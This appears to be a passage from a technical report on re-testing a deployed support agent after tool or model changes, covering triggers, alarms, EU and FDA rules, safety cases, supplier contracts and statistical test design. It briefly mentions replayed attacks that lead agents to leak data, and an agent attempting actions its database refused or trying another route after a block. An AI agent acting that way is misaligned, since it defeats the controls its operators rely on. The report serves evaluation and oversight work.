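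MCP tools can carry hints about whether they only read data or might destroy it, but the hints are a poor substitute for classifying the tools. Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with their own labels for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. For 20 tools, following the hints would have skipped a human approval that the labels required. Their labels are also disputable, since one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them and agreed with only 75. The company has only 12 enabled tools, so it can classify them by hand.

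A tool that only reads can still cause harm, because the agent can pass on what it reads, as in the Northgate example. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat any outgoing call as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. Their rule would have required approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have added only nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. It caught the 11 extra attacks only because it treated web page requests as possible leaks.

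### A trigger table for the support agent

The table below combines Srivastava's link between evidence and components, Waghmare and Sufi's attention to what can be undone, and the earlier findings on how tools and models change. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| What changed | Worst effect the tool permits | Immediate action | Extent of re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service adds a tool | Unknown, so assume irreversible | Block it by leaving it off the allowed list | None while blocked; full if the company enables it |
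| New wording for a tool that searches public help pages | A wrong answer that staff can correct | Accept, once a person has read the new text | A sample of requests from the whole test set |
| New definition for the ticket-filing tool | One customer reads another's details; irreversible | Require human approval for each ticket | Full, because the model reads the definition in every run |
| Probes show different answers from the customer search | The agent discloses the wrong record; irreversible | Require human approval for replies that use a record | All test requests that use the search |
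| Probes show a new default in the repository tool | Private code becomes public; irreversible | Remove write access | All test requests that use the repository |
| The database accepts a test change that it used to refuse | Altered or deleted records; partly restorable from backups | Remove write access | Full, because the clean result depended on the refusals |
| An endpoint moves to an unfamiliar host | Unknown, so assume irreversible | Block until the supplier confirms the move | Probes first, then as for a new handler if answers differ |
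| Repeated tests show that the hosted model has changed | Anything the access tokens allow | Require human approval for every write | The saved conversations at once, then full |
| The agent takes a prohibited action in service | The harm that occurred, and repeats of it | Block the tool involved | Full, with new requests based on the incident |
| The date arrives, or the company has accepted five small changes | Unknown, but no sign of trouble | Accept | Full |

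A new tool definition needs tests across the whole range of requests, while a new handler usually needs only the tests that use the tool. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots between minor changes, which need targeted tests, and changes to core behaviour or physical authority, which may need a new evaluation.

A different company would place several rows elsewhere in the table. If the support agent's access token couldn't create repositories, a new default for repository creation would hardly matter. If the ticketing service kept each customer's tickets strictly separate, the company could accept new wording for the ticket tool while it retested.

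### What interim restrictions cost

Human approval can take a lot of staff time, even though it looks like the mildest restriction. Waghmare and Sufi's rule required approval about 1.6 times per harmless run. At that rate, the support agent's 2,000 monthly requests would produce about 3,150 approval requests, and people would soon stop reading them. Requiring approval only for one changed tool that the agent calls in 6 per cent of runs would affect 120 requests a month, or four a day. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how 35 developers handle their agents' risks, seven developers had users confirm or revise what the agent did and eight limited its tools. Such controls made the agents less flexible or added work for people.

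A restriction has to close off the route to harm. Srivastava points out that sending an agent less traffic limits the number of people affected but leaves the route open, and that the restriction must be enforced outside the model. For the support agent, this would mean removing the permission to create repositories from its access token rather than telling it in its instructions not to create them.

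Restricting an agent also changes it. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how to assess such changes from existing logs. An agent may try something else after a refusal, and existing logs don't show what it would try. In a test environment, 7,200 logged episodes weren't enough to decide whether to adopt either of two new safety gates. Rerunning only the episodes that each gate would have blocked, starting from saved states, led to the same decisions as a live test and took about half as many agent calls.

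If its ticketing tool is blocked, the support agent might write the customer's complaint somewhere less private. So the company should prepare its restricted versions in advance and test them when it runs the original 300 requests. Otherwise, if the agent's evaluation stopped being valid in an emergency, the company would have to replace it with an untested version. Refusing calls at a gateway, rather than removing the tool from the model's list, at least keeps the model's initial input the same as in the baseline.

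### The alarm load

Even a good detector can produce more alarms than a company can handle. Suppose a deployer tests 40 tools every day, and each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. In a 30-day month it will get

40 × 30 × 0.01 = 12 false alarms

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the deployer will get about one false alarm a month. If each of the 12 false alarms led to a full evaluation, the deployer would carry out 3,600 unnecessary test runs a month, more than the support agent's entire workload.

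The support agent has 12 enabled tools, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce 3.6 false alarms a month. Real changes may well be rarer. Wang and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the servers they followed changed their version label in a month. If the agent's three services release new versions as often, there will be about 0.7 releases a month. Even if the detector catches every one, only about one alarm in six will be real at the 1 per cent rate, compared with about two in three at 0.1 per cent.

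A stricter threshold reduces false alarms by ignoring small differences, some of which are real. It is often better to keep the sensitive test and repeat it with fresh probes after each alarm. If the two tests are independent, both will give a false alarm only 0.01 per cent of the time, and the deployer with 40 tools will get a confirmed false alarm about once every eight months. If each test catches a real change 95 per cent of the time, both will catch it 90 per cent of the time. The tests aren't always independent, though. An outage at the supplier could set off both, and during a partial rollout the second set of probes might reach a machine without the update.

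This arithmetic assumes every alarm is either true or false, but in practice some are unclear. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a four-month pilot of AgentEval, which recorded eight genuine regressions, three false positives and 12 borderline alerts. That is only about six alerts a month, but more than half were borderline. The company needs to name someone to decide those cases and set a deadline after which the agent stays restricted until the retest is done.

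### How long a missed change stays unseen

If a change triggers no alarm, it goes unnoticed until the next full sweep. With a sweep every *T* days, and a change equally likely on any day, that takes *T*/2 days on average and *T* days at worst. For a monthly sweep the average is 15 days, in which the support agent handles about 1,000 requests. If the change raised the rate of prohibited actions to 5 per cent, the agent would take about 50 of them in that time, compared with about 12 under a weekly sweep.

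That calculation assumes that the sweep always finds the change. If each sweep finds it with probability *d*, the average delay becomes *T*(1/*d* − 1/2), because several sweeps may miss the change. For example, if a new handler gives different answers to 5 per cent of inputs, three random probes would find it 14 per cent of the time, so a monthly sweep of that size would take about 200 days on average to detect it. With 59 probes a month, the average delay falls to about 17 days.

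Spreading the same probes over the month shortens the detection delay further. Running fourteen probes a week would detect the change in about 10 days on average, with roughly the same number of calls. Running two probes a night instead would save less than a day.

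## When laws and assurance standards require a new assessment

The support agent's owner chose what would trigger a re-evaluation, but for some agents the law sets when a new assessment is due. The EU's AI Act requires one after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree on future changes with it in advance. Both rules suit products that change only when their makers decide, so they work poorly for agents that use hosted tools, which others can change without notice.

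### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The rule on substantial modification applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses, including credit scoring, safety components of critical infrastructure and software that sorts job applications. Technical support isn't among them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes customer-service agents as high-risk only if they form part of credit or insurance decisions.

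Suppose the company builds a second agent, which ranks job applicants and looks up their records with a hosted search tool. Before using it, the company must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the agent meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Months later, the supplier changes the search without notice to return the nearest match, as in the Northgate example. The agent then scores some applicants on other people's records.

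Under Article 3(23), this is a substantial modification if it meets four conditions:

| Condition | Does the new search meet it? |
|---|---|
| There is a change to an AI system | Probably; the supplier changed only its own service, but the agent's rankings depend on it |
| The system is already on the market or in service | Yes |
| The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment | Yes, unless the assessment covered wrong matches |
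| The change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose | Probably; the purpose is the same, but the rankings are less accurate |

The third condition gives the company some flexibility. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad one covers more later changes. But a sentence warning that suppliers may change their tools would probably not be enough to cover those changes. For systems that keep learning in use, *Recital 128* of the Act exempts changes only if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them. The company could meet a similar standard by testing the agent beforehand with a search that returns wrong records. If the agent still met the requirements, the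 company could argue that it had foreseen this kind of change.

The fourth condition makes the legal test narrower than the one for an evaluation, because the law requires a new assessment only if the change affects compliance. In practice, the company can't tell whether it does without repeating some of its tests. If the change is substantial, the Act treats the agent as a new system. CERRE points to the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer needn't repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect. That helps more with a new handler than with a new tool definition, which can affect every run.

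The Act also applies to each system separately. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which improves the estimates for elderly patients. The ward alarm may now perform worse because its makers validated it with the old estimates. The patients' risk has changed even though perhaps no system has undergone a substantial modification.

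### Provider, deployer and tool supplier

Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system. The company is both, because it built the ranking agent for its own use. If it had bought the agent from a vendor, the vendor would be the provider.

| Role | Main duties when a tool changes |
|---|---|
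| Provider of the agent | Monitor the agent in use, decide whether the change is substantial, and reassess the agent if it is |
| Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, watch how the agent performs, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks to the provider |
| Tool supplier | Agree in writing what information, access and help the provider will get |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Keep documentation up to date for companies that build on the model |

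Article 25 complicates this division because a third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider loses that role for the modified system. Read literally, this could make the search supplier responsible for a recruitment agent it doesn't know about. The rule is probably not meant for this case, since the supplier updated a service for all its customers and may not count as having modified anyone's AI system. According to CERRE, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions in June 2026. The company should assume that it still has the duty to reassess.

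The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, restates the supplier's duty. The written agreement must give the provider what it needs to comply fully with the Act, and a breach can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source tools, other than general-purpose models, are exempt. The rule has no provision on notice of changes, so the company has to add a notice requirement to the agreement.

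### What applies in December 2026

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so as of December 2026 the Act doesn't yet require anyone to reassess the ranking agent after a substantial modification, or to sign the written agreement.

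The AI Act's duties for general-purpose model providers have applied since August 2025, and most of its remaining rules since 2 August 2026. These include a transparency rule under which customers must be able to tell that the support agent is AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

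An agent that enters service before its deadline is also exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. Agents intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. It is unclear whether a supplier's new handler changes the agent's "design". If it does, an agent could lose its exemption without its owner noticing.

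Silent changes may cause legal problems even when none of them is substantial. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. On that reading, a company that keeps no baseline and runs no checks has a compliance problem even before a tool changes.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

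The maker of an AI medical device normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has also let the agency authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without another submission. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

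1. A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make, all within the device's intended use.
2. A modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will handle data, retrain the model, test each change against fixed criteria and release the update.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

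The company could write a similar plan for the support agent's ticketing tool. It might permit new wording and new optional inputs. The protocol might require 300 fresh requests without a prohibited action, and no rise in attempted violations when the model replays the 20 saved conversations. The impact assessment would cover the risk that new wording leads the agent to link different customers' tickets. Fixing the pass mark in advance makes it harder for staff to excuse a bad result later, and assessing changes in combination addresses updates that are unsafe only together.

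The plan works less well when someone else makes the change. A device maker can test an update before patients encounter it and abandon it if it fails. The support agent's customers may encounter a new handler before the company knows about it, and if the handler fails the company's tests, the company can only restrict or drop the tool. A supplier that has never seen the plan also won't limit itself to the changes on the list. A gateway that holds back new definitions solves most of these problems for changes to wording and inputs. For handler changes, the company needs the supplier to give notice and keep the old version running during the tests.

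### Safety cases with versioned evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long relied on them. A common format has claims, which are either true or false, evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. A small safety case for the support agent might look like this:

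| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tested configuration takes a prohibited action in at most 1 per cent of runs | 300 clean runs on 3 March |
| The agent in service has the same configuration and faces similar requests | Definition hashes, probe results and request logs |
| The agent in service takes a prohibited action in at most 1 per cent of runs | The two claims above |

Traditional safety cases assume that the configuration stays fixed after certification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that this assumption fails when a third party can update the model. One of their four reusable patterns, for continuous evolution, ties claims to versioned evidence so that the case can be kept current as the system is updated and redeployed. They envisage software that revises the case after each round of design or testing,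 reviewers who check it, and a registry that lets auditors trace what changed. If the ticketing service rewrote a definition, the second and third claims would be unsupported until the company retested.

The pattern works only if something reports the new version. After a silent change, every label in the safety case still matches, so the case looks complete. The company can reduce this risk by giving the evidence for the second claim an expiry time. If a probe result counts for only 24 hours, a night without probes weakens the case automatically. Changes that the probes don't detect can still go unnoticed.

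### VITAL and revalidation by risk

Retesting everything after every change would be wasteful for an agent that can do little harm. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a framework for agents in drug development that links the amount of evidence to the risk. The team includes staff from AstraZeneca, the clinical research company IQVIA and NVIDIA. VITAL scores an agent as

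*R* = *A* × *M*(reversibility) × *M*(transparency) × *M*(patient impact)

*A* measures autonomy, from 1 for retrieving information to 10 for an agent that changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency range from 1 to 1.5, and the one for patient impact ranges from 1 to 3. A score from 10 up to 20 is "high". Some effects on patients set a minimum category whatever the score.

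Organisations outside medicine can replace patient impact with a consequence that matters to them. The support agent carries out approved kinds of action, so *A* is 7. A disclosure is hard to reverse (1.5), the agent's decisions are partly explainable (1.25), and the harm to customers might rate 1.25. The score is 7 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 16.4, which is in the high category. These categories are fragile because the multipliers are illustrative and not based on data. When Burugupalli and colleagues tried smaller multipliers, three of their four example agents moved down a category.

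A more useful idea is that *A* should reflect both what the agent normally does and what it could do if a control failed. If the code repository's operator expanded an access token's permissions, the support agent's score could rise even though the agent behaved as before.

The score determines how much testing, monitoring and documentation the agent needs. VITAL calls for revalidation after material changes to models, prompts, tools, data sources, permissions or intended use. It also requires a register of outside dependencies that records who owns each one, how to handle incidents and what to use instead. The organisation running the drug trial remains accountable for the risk, even where suppliers are responsible for their own releases.

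Nobody has yet shown that VITAL improves decisions about revalidation. Burugupalli and colleagues plan a 12- to 18-month study of three to five agents. They also suggest having assessors apply the framework before and after deliberate changes to an agent, without knowing which changes should matter. Such a test would be useful for hosted tools, particularly because VITAL doesn't yet cover workflows in which several organisations share control.

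### How the four approaches compare

| Approach | What counts as a change | Who has to notice it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | The provider, with reports from deployers | A new conformity assessment, with new tests where the change had an effect |
| FDA plan | A change to the device; the plan lists those that need no new submission | The device maker, which normally makes the change | Results that meet the criteria in the protocol |
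| Safety case | Anything that removes support from a claim | Whoever maintains the case | New evidence and, if necessary, a new argument |
| VITAL | A material change to the agent, its tools, data, permissions or use | The organisation that runs the agent | Tests and records in proportion to the risk |

All four leave it to someone other than the tool supplier to notice changes, but a contract can give the supplier part of that job.

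### Notice clauses for a supplier contract

No standard set of clauses exists for this purpose. The following would cover the main gaps for the support agent:

| Subject | What the supplier agrees to do | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "change" | Count anything that could alter a call's answer or effect, including definitions, handlers, defaults, data sources, permissions and rollbacks | The supplier might otherwise announce only new features |
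| Advance notice | Give 14 days' notice that names the affected tools and describes the new behaviour | The company can choose the right tests and run them in time |
| Overlap | Offer the new version in a test account and keep the old one in service until the notice period ends | Customers don't meet an untested version |
| Version label | Return a label with every response, and change it with every release | The company can spot partial rollouts |
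| Urgent fixes | Give notice the same day | The company can restrict the tool while it retests |
| Faults | Report accidental changes on discovery, with the dates and requests affected | Nobody can give advance notice of an accident |
| Subcontractors | Obtain the same notice from its own suppliers and pass it on | A tool may depend on another company's service |
| Testing | Permit regular probes and safety tests | Standard terms may restrict them |
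| Records | Keep a dated log of changes and share it after an incident | The company can work out which runs a change affected |

The fourteen-day notice period is a judgement. The original 300 runs took one working day, but the company also needs time to investigate failures, adjust the agent and test it again. A supplier that releases updates every week may refuse to keep old versions for that long. The company could then accept shorter notice for tools that only read public information and insist on fourteen days for tools that write data.

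The contract with the model provider should cover system prompts, safety filters, routing and serving software as well as the weights. A large provider is unlikely to rewrite its terms for a small customer, and public disclosure is too patchy to replace a contract. From December 2027, the ranking agent's owner can at least cite the legal requirement for a written agreement, while the support agent's owner will have only its bargaining power.

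The contract should also let the company leave without penalty after an unannounced change. To use that right, the company has to show that a change took place, so it should keep its dated probe results even when the supplier has promised to give notice.

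## Running the re-evaluation and comparing it with the baseline

Suppose the ticketing service gives fourteen days' notice of a new description for its ticket-filing tool and keeps the old version running in the meantime. The support agent's owner has to find out whether the agent still stays within its 1 per cent limit on prohibited actions. It can do so in five steps:

1. Select the test requests that the change could affect.
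2. Run the old and new versions side by side on those requests, if the old version still exists.
3. Run enough requests to detect any rise in prohibited actions that would matter.
4. Grade both versions with the same grader and compare them.
5. Renew the safety conclusion, narrow it or withdraw it, following rules written before the first run.

### Selecting the tests

The re-evaluation needs to cover the full range of requests if the tool's description has changed, but just the requests that use the tool if only its handler has changed. The transcripts from the original evaluation show which requests used the tool.

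Suppose the repository tool's handler changes, and the agent called that tool in 18 of the 300 runs, or 6 per cent. Without a retest, the worst-case limit is 7 per cent, as before. If the company reruns those 18 requests and finds no prohibited actions, the rate of prohibited actions among runs that use the tool is at most about 15 per cent, and the overall limit falls to 1 + 0.06 × 15 = 1.9 per cent. If it tests 60 such requests, a fifth of the number in a full test, and again finds none, the limit falls to 1.3 per cent. The company can find the extra requests in its logs, because the agent uses the tool about 120 times a month in service. Each overall limit is the sum of two limits that hold with 95 per cent confidence, so it holds with only about 90 per cent confidence.

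Researchers have tried to automate the choice of which tests to rerun, but their methods don't yet suit hosted tools. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) uses records of past runs to pick a subset of tests, and it had the most difficulty when the agent's framework changed. *CASPER* (2026) ranks groups of tests by how likely a given change is to break them, but leaves changes to tool integrations for future work. The underlying problem, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out, is that developers can't tell from a change to an agent which test questions it affects.

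*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a small, frozen set of core tasks and past failures after any change of model, prompt or data. The tests check for broken rules, such as a weakened refusal, and allow harmless differences in wording. The 20 saved conversations in which the support agent attempted something the database refused would be a good start for this set.

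### Running both versions at once

If the company tests the new tool in June and compares the result with March's, any difference could come from the tool, the hosted model, the test data or the grader. The company can rule out most of these explanations by running both the old and new tools in June, alternating between them on the same requests and resetting the test accounts each time. A fault at the model provider would then affect both versions about equally.

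The March results are still useful, because comparing them with the old tool's results in June shows whether anything else has changed. In Zhang and Esposito's data, the interview agent improved by 0.34 standard deviations in late May, and no recorded release explains the change. If the developers had released an update that week, anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the update with the whole improvement.

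*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two checks on the comparison. One compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The other includes known changes, which the test should detect. For the support agent, the company would compare two sets of runs with the old tool, then compare the old tool with a copy it has deliberately broken.

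The old version often no longer exists, especially after a silent change. The company then cannot isolate the effect of the change, but it can still renew its safety conclusion. Whether the agent meets a limit of 1 per cent depends only on how it behaves now, so 300 fresh clean runs would support that conclusion without a comparison.

### Separating a tool change from a model change

Suppose the model provider retires the support agent's snapshot in the same fortnight. If the company changes the tool and the model together and the agent gets worse, it can't tell which change was responsible. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) makes the same point about studies that compare coding tools running on different models. To separate the causes, the company has to test all four combinations. The results might look like this:

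| Rate of prohibited actions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old ticket tool | 2% | 2% |
| New ticket tool | 2% | 6% |

In this invented example, neither change alone raises the rate, but together they raise it by four percentage points. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size is 6 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 4. Perhaps the new model follows the tool's advice to link similar tickets, while the old model ignored it. The tool alone would have been responsible if both rates in the bottom row had been 6 per cent, and the model alone if both rates in the right-hand column had been 6 per cent.

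Interactions between settings are common enough to be worth checking for. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of five settings on four scientific tasks. Giving the agent more time made it finish more often with all three models, but its average score fell with the small and medium models and rose with the large one. A team that tested the time limit with only one model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about at least one of the others.

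Testing only some combinations of model and scaffold can also give misleading results. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analyses 166 runs of coding agents, in which 93 models appeared in only one scaffold. Across all runs, scaffolds seemed to account for 38 per cent of the variation in ability. Among the models and scaffolds that each appeared in at least two combinations, the figure was 14 per cent. *MedicalHarness* (2026) offers a template for a complete design. It runs every model in every harness several times and splits the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the harness, their interaction, and chance differences between repeated runs.

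Averages over a whole test set can still hide an effect. In Gringras's data on scaffolds, the interaction between the scaffold and the set of questions was 3.2 times as large as the scaffold's average effect. The company should therefore compare results for each type of request as well as overall.

Measuring an interaction between two changes takes about four times as many runs as measuring a simple difference of the same size, because each combination needs about twice as many runs and there are four combinations instead of two. It therefore makes sense to start with the combination the company intends to use. If the agent completes 300 clean runs with that combination, the company may not need to know what each change did alone.

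### Live, recorded and simulated tools

The company also has to decide what answers the agent's calls during the test.

| What answers the calls | What it holds still | What it can hide | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The live service, through a test account | Nothing on the supplier's side | Differences between test and production accounts | The final test of the current agent |
| Recorded responses | Every recorded answer | Any change to the handler | Testing a new model or new instructions |
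| A simulated service | The rules that its builders wrote | Behaviour that the builders didn't know about | Rare, dangerous or future situations |

Live tools give the most direct evidence, but they are hard to use at scale. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) explains that live customer-support tools limit how often a tester can call them, risk altering real customers' data and often have no separate test environment. The study used simulated versions of 281 tools instead. Live services also change between runs, and *MultiVerse* (2026) notes that this makes scores from different dates hard to compare.

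Recordings solve that problem but can hide the change the company wants to test. If the software answers every call with a response saved in March, the new handler never runs. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) measured the consequences using six invented incidents. In one, a customer asked to trade about $1,000 of stock, and a faulty tool read the amount as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 worth. For each incident, they wrote a corrected tool that blocked the harmful action. They then made 192 altered copies of the corrected tools, some of which let the action through again.

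A test that used recordings throughout detected none of the 192 altered copies. When Chawla and Koul replayed only the model's original call and ran the tool's code live, the test detected 51, including every copy that let the unsafe action through. Of the other 141 copies, 110 either made no difference to the decision on the recorded input or changed code that the input never reached, and 31 changed only details that the test ignored. The incidents were small and the model's responses were simulated, so the experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how well it would work on a real agent.

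The support agent's owner can use the same method on a hosted tool by using a test account to send the new handler the 20 calls that the database refused in March. If the handler accepts any of them, it no longer prevents those violations. This test doesn't require running the model, but it can't show how the model would react to a new tool description, because the model wrote those calls after reading the old one.

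To test a new model, the software sends it live requests but answers its tool calls with recorded responses, so the tools stay exactly as they were. The recording has no matching response when the new model makes a call that the old one never made. *Firefly* (2026) handles such calls with a language model, which adapts a similar saved response or returns an error. In its evaluation, 78.9 per cent of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. The adapted responses could contain mistakes, and an error that the real tool would never have returned might change what the agent does next.

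Simulated tools let the company repeat the same conditions and test harmful actions safely, but their accuracy depends on what their builders know about the real tools. The simulated services in *MultiVerse* follow published documentation, so they leave out undocumented rules, and by default they also leave out outages. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with 50 real interactions, half of them failures. Versions based on documentation alone tended to return generic errors instead of Lark's specific ones. Adding information about how the real tools behaved roughly tripled the similarity between simulated and real responses.

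Even a reasonable simulation can make grading less accurate. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model judging agents' work recognised 96.7 per cent of successful tasks when the agents used real tools and 91.3 per cent when they used simulated ones. It recognised 87.5 per cent of failures in both cases. The company can use simulations to find problems, but its final 300 runs should use the live services through test accounts.

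### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2 per cent of runs, and its owner wants to know if a new tool raises this to 5 per cent. The usual standard is a test with 80 per cent power at the two-sided 5 per cent level. Such a test detects a real rise of this size 80 per cent of the time, and reports a difference 5 per cent of the time when there is none. Select Statistics gives the standard formula for the number of runs *n* that each version needs:

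*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.05, this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585

A slightly different version of the formula gives 588, so planning for about 590 independent runs per version, or 1,180 in total, is reasonable. With 300 per version, the owner would have only about a 52 per cent chance of detecting the rise. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can do such calculations.

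Changes in rarer events take far more runs to detect. A rise from 0.5 to 1 per cent would take about 4,700 per version. The support agent's owner can get an earlier warning by comparing attempted violations, which are more common. The database refused an attempt in 20 of the 300 runs (6.7 per cent), and detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 310 runs per version.

These figures assume that every run uses a different request. With *m* runs per request, the total has to increase by the same factor as in the original evaluation, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) uses a correlation *ρ* of about 0.2 when planning a study of agents. At that value, the 590 runs become:

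| Runs per request | Different requests per version | Total runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590 | 590 |
| 2 | 354 | 708 |
| 5 | 213 | 1,065 |
| 10 | 166 | 1,660 |

The correlation varies, so the company should estimate it from its own runs. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports a value of 0.077 for ten runs on each of 36 facts, which raised the number of runs needed per group from 97 to 164. Ignoring the correlation can make a result look much more precise than it is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that doing so made the standard error on one reading test about three times too small.

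A company with thousands of real requests learns more from running 590 different requests once than from running 118 requests five times each, unless it wants to know how the agent behaves on one particular request. For example, it should repeat a request that failed only with the new tool, to find out whether the failure was a fluke. Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs per configuration, but they were comparing hundreds of configurations on only four tasks. In their study, 42 per cent of the configurations finished a task in some runs but not in others, so a single run meant little.

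Running both versions on the same requests can reduce the number of requests needed. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another. If every request that failed with the old tool also failed with the new one, detecting a rise from 2 to 5 per cent would take about 250 requests per version. If the failures were unrelated, it would still take 590. The true number is probably in between, so 590 is a safe choice.

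The company tested the support agent at a temperature of 0.7 and should retest it at the same setting. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make a model's answers more consistent, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between questions.

### When the grader changes

The comparison also depends on the grader, which may have changed since the baseline. The support agent's grader is a script in the company's repository, but it reads records through the three hosted services. If the repository service renamed the field that marks a repository as private, the script might no longer find any public repositories.

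Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, shows how large unnoticed measurement errors can be. Liu audited two respected public agent rankings, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and τ²-bench, using only their published files. In one HAL test, agents change flight reservations for simulated customers. On the tasks that involve the airline's database, a general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower than one written for the test.

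The gap came from the way runs ended. The grader ran only when the agent transferred the customer to a person or the simulated customer closed the conversation. The general-purpose scaffold often sent a final message and stopped, so the grader scored only 51 per cent of its runs and 98 per cent of the other scaffold's. HAL recorded the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded them under the test's own rules, the general-purpose scaffold's score rose from 30 to 43 per cent, and the overall gap disappeared.

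In a safety test, the same fault could make an agent look safer than it is. If the support agent's software recorded a prohibited action only when the grader reported one, an ungraded run would count as clean. If half of the 300 runs were ungraded, the real upper limit would be about 2 per cent instead of 1.

Regrading old runs can introduce new errors. τ²-bench lets users apply a newer grader to saved runs by replaying each run in a rebuilt environment. In some telecom tests, the agent had worked without a simulated customer, and the software identified these runs by looking for one particular agent name. Four files used a slightly different name, so the software left out some of the tools those runs had used, and the replayed calls to those tools failed. The software issued warnings but still printed scores, which were 59 to 82 points lower than before. A file with the expected name kept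 its original score, which confirmed the cause.

Even a correct update to a grader can change the results. An announced fix to τ²-bench's banking tests moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Revised criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks changed the grade on 77 of 800 saved runs, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings about their leaderboard and added warnings within five weeks, although the archived scores stayed the same. Liu recommends recording the versions of the grader and the test data, as the company's baseline already does. The support agent's owner could also adapt Liu's other inexpensive checks:

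- Report how many runs the grader actually scored, and never count an ungraded run as clean.

- Regrade the March runs with the current grader and review every verdict that changes.
- Label each logged action with whoever took it. In 68 per cent of 2,334 airline records, HAL's list of the agent's actions also included actions by the grader.

The company should also give the grader some runs with known violations, to confirm that it still detects them.

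Human reviewers can cause the same problem. In Zhang and Esposito's study, a stricter reviewer hid an improvement of 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026. From early May to early August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the change in reviewers lowered the average by 0.34, so the visible gain was only 0.13 (the figures are rounded).

A single correction for strictness wouldn't have been enough, because the new reviewer gave much lower marks for delays in the conversation but almost the same marks for its structure. The new reviewer also reported critical failures in only 2.0 per cent of interviews, compared with 5.0 per cent for the original reviewer. Zhang and Esposito could tell the reviewers' effect on the scores from the agent's only because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches. They recommend having two people score part of every batch and keeping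 at least one reviewer across batches. For the same reason, a company that replaces a model grader should first have the old and new versions grade the same runs.

### Renewing, narrowing or withdrawing the conclusion

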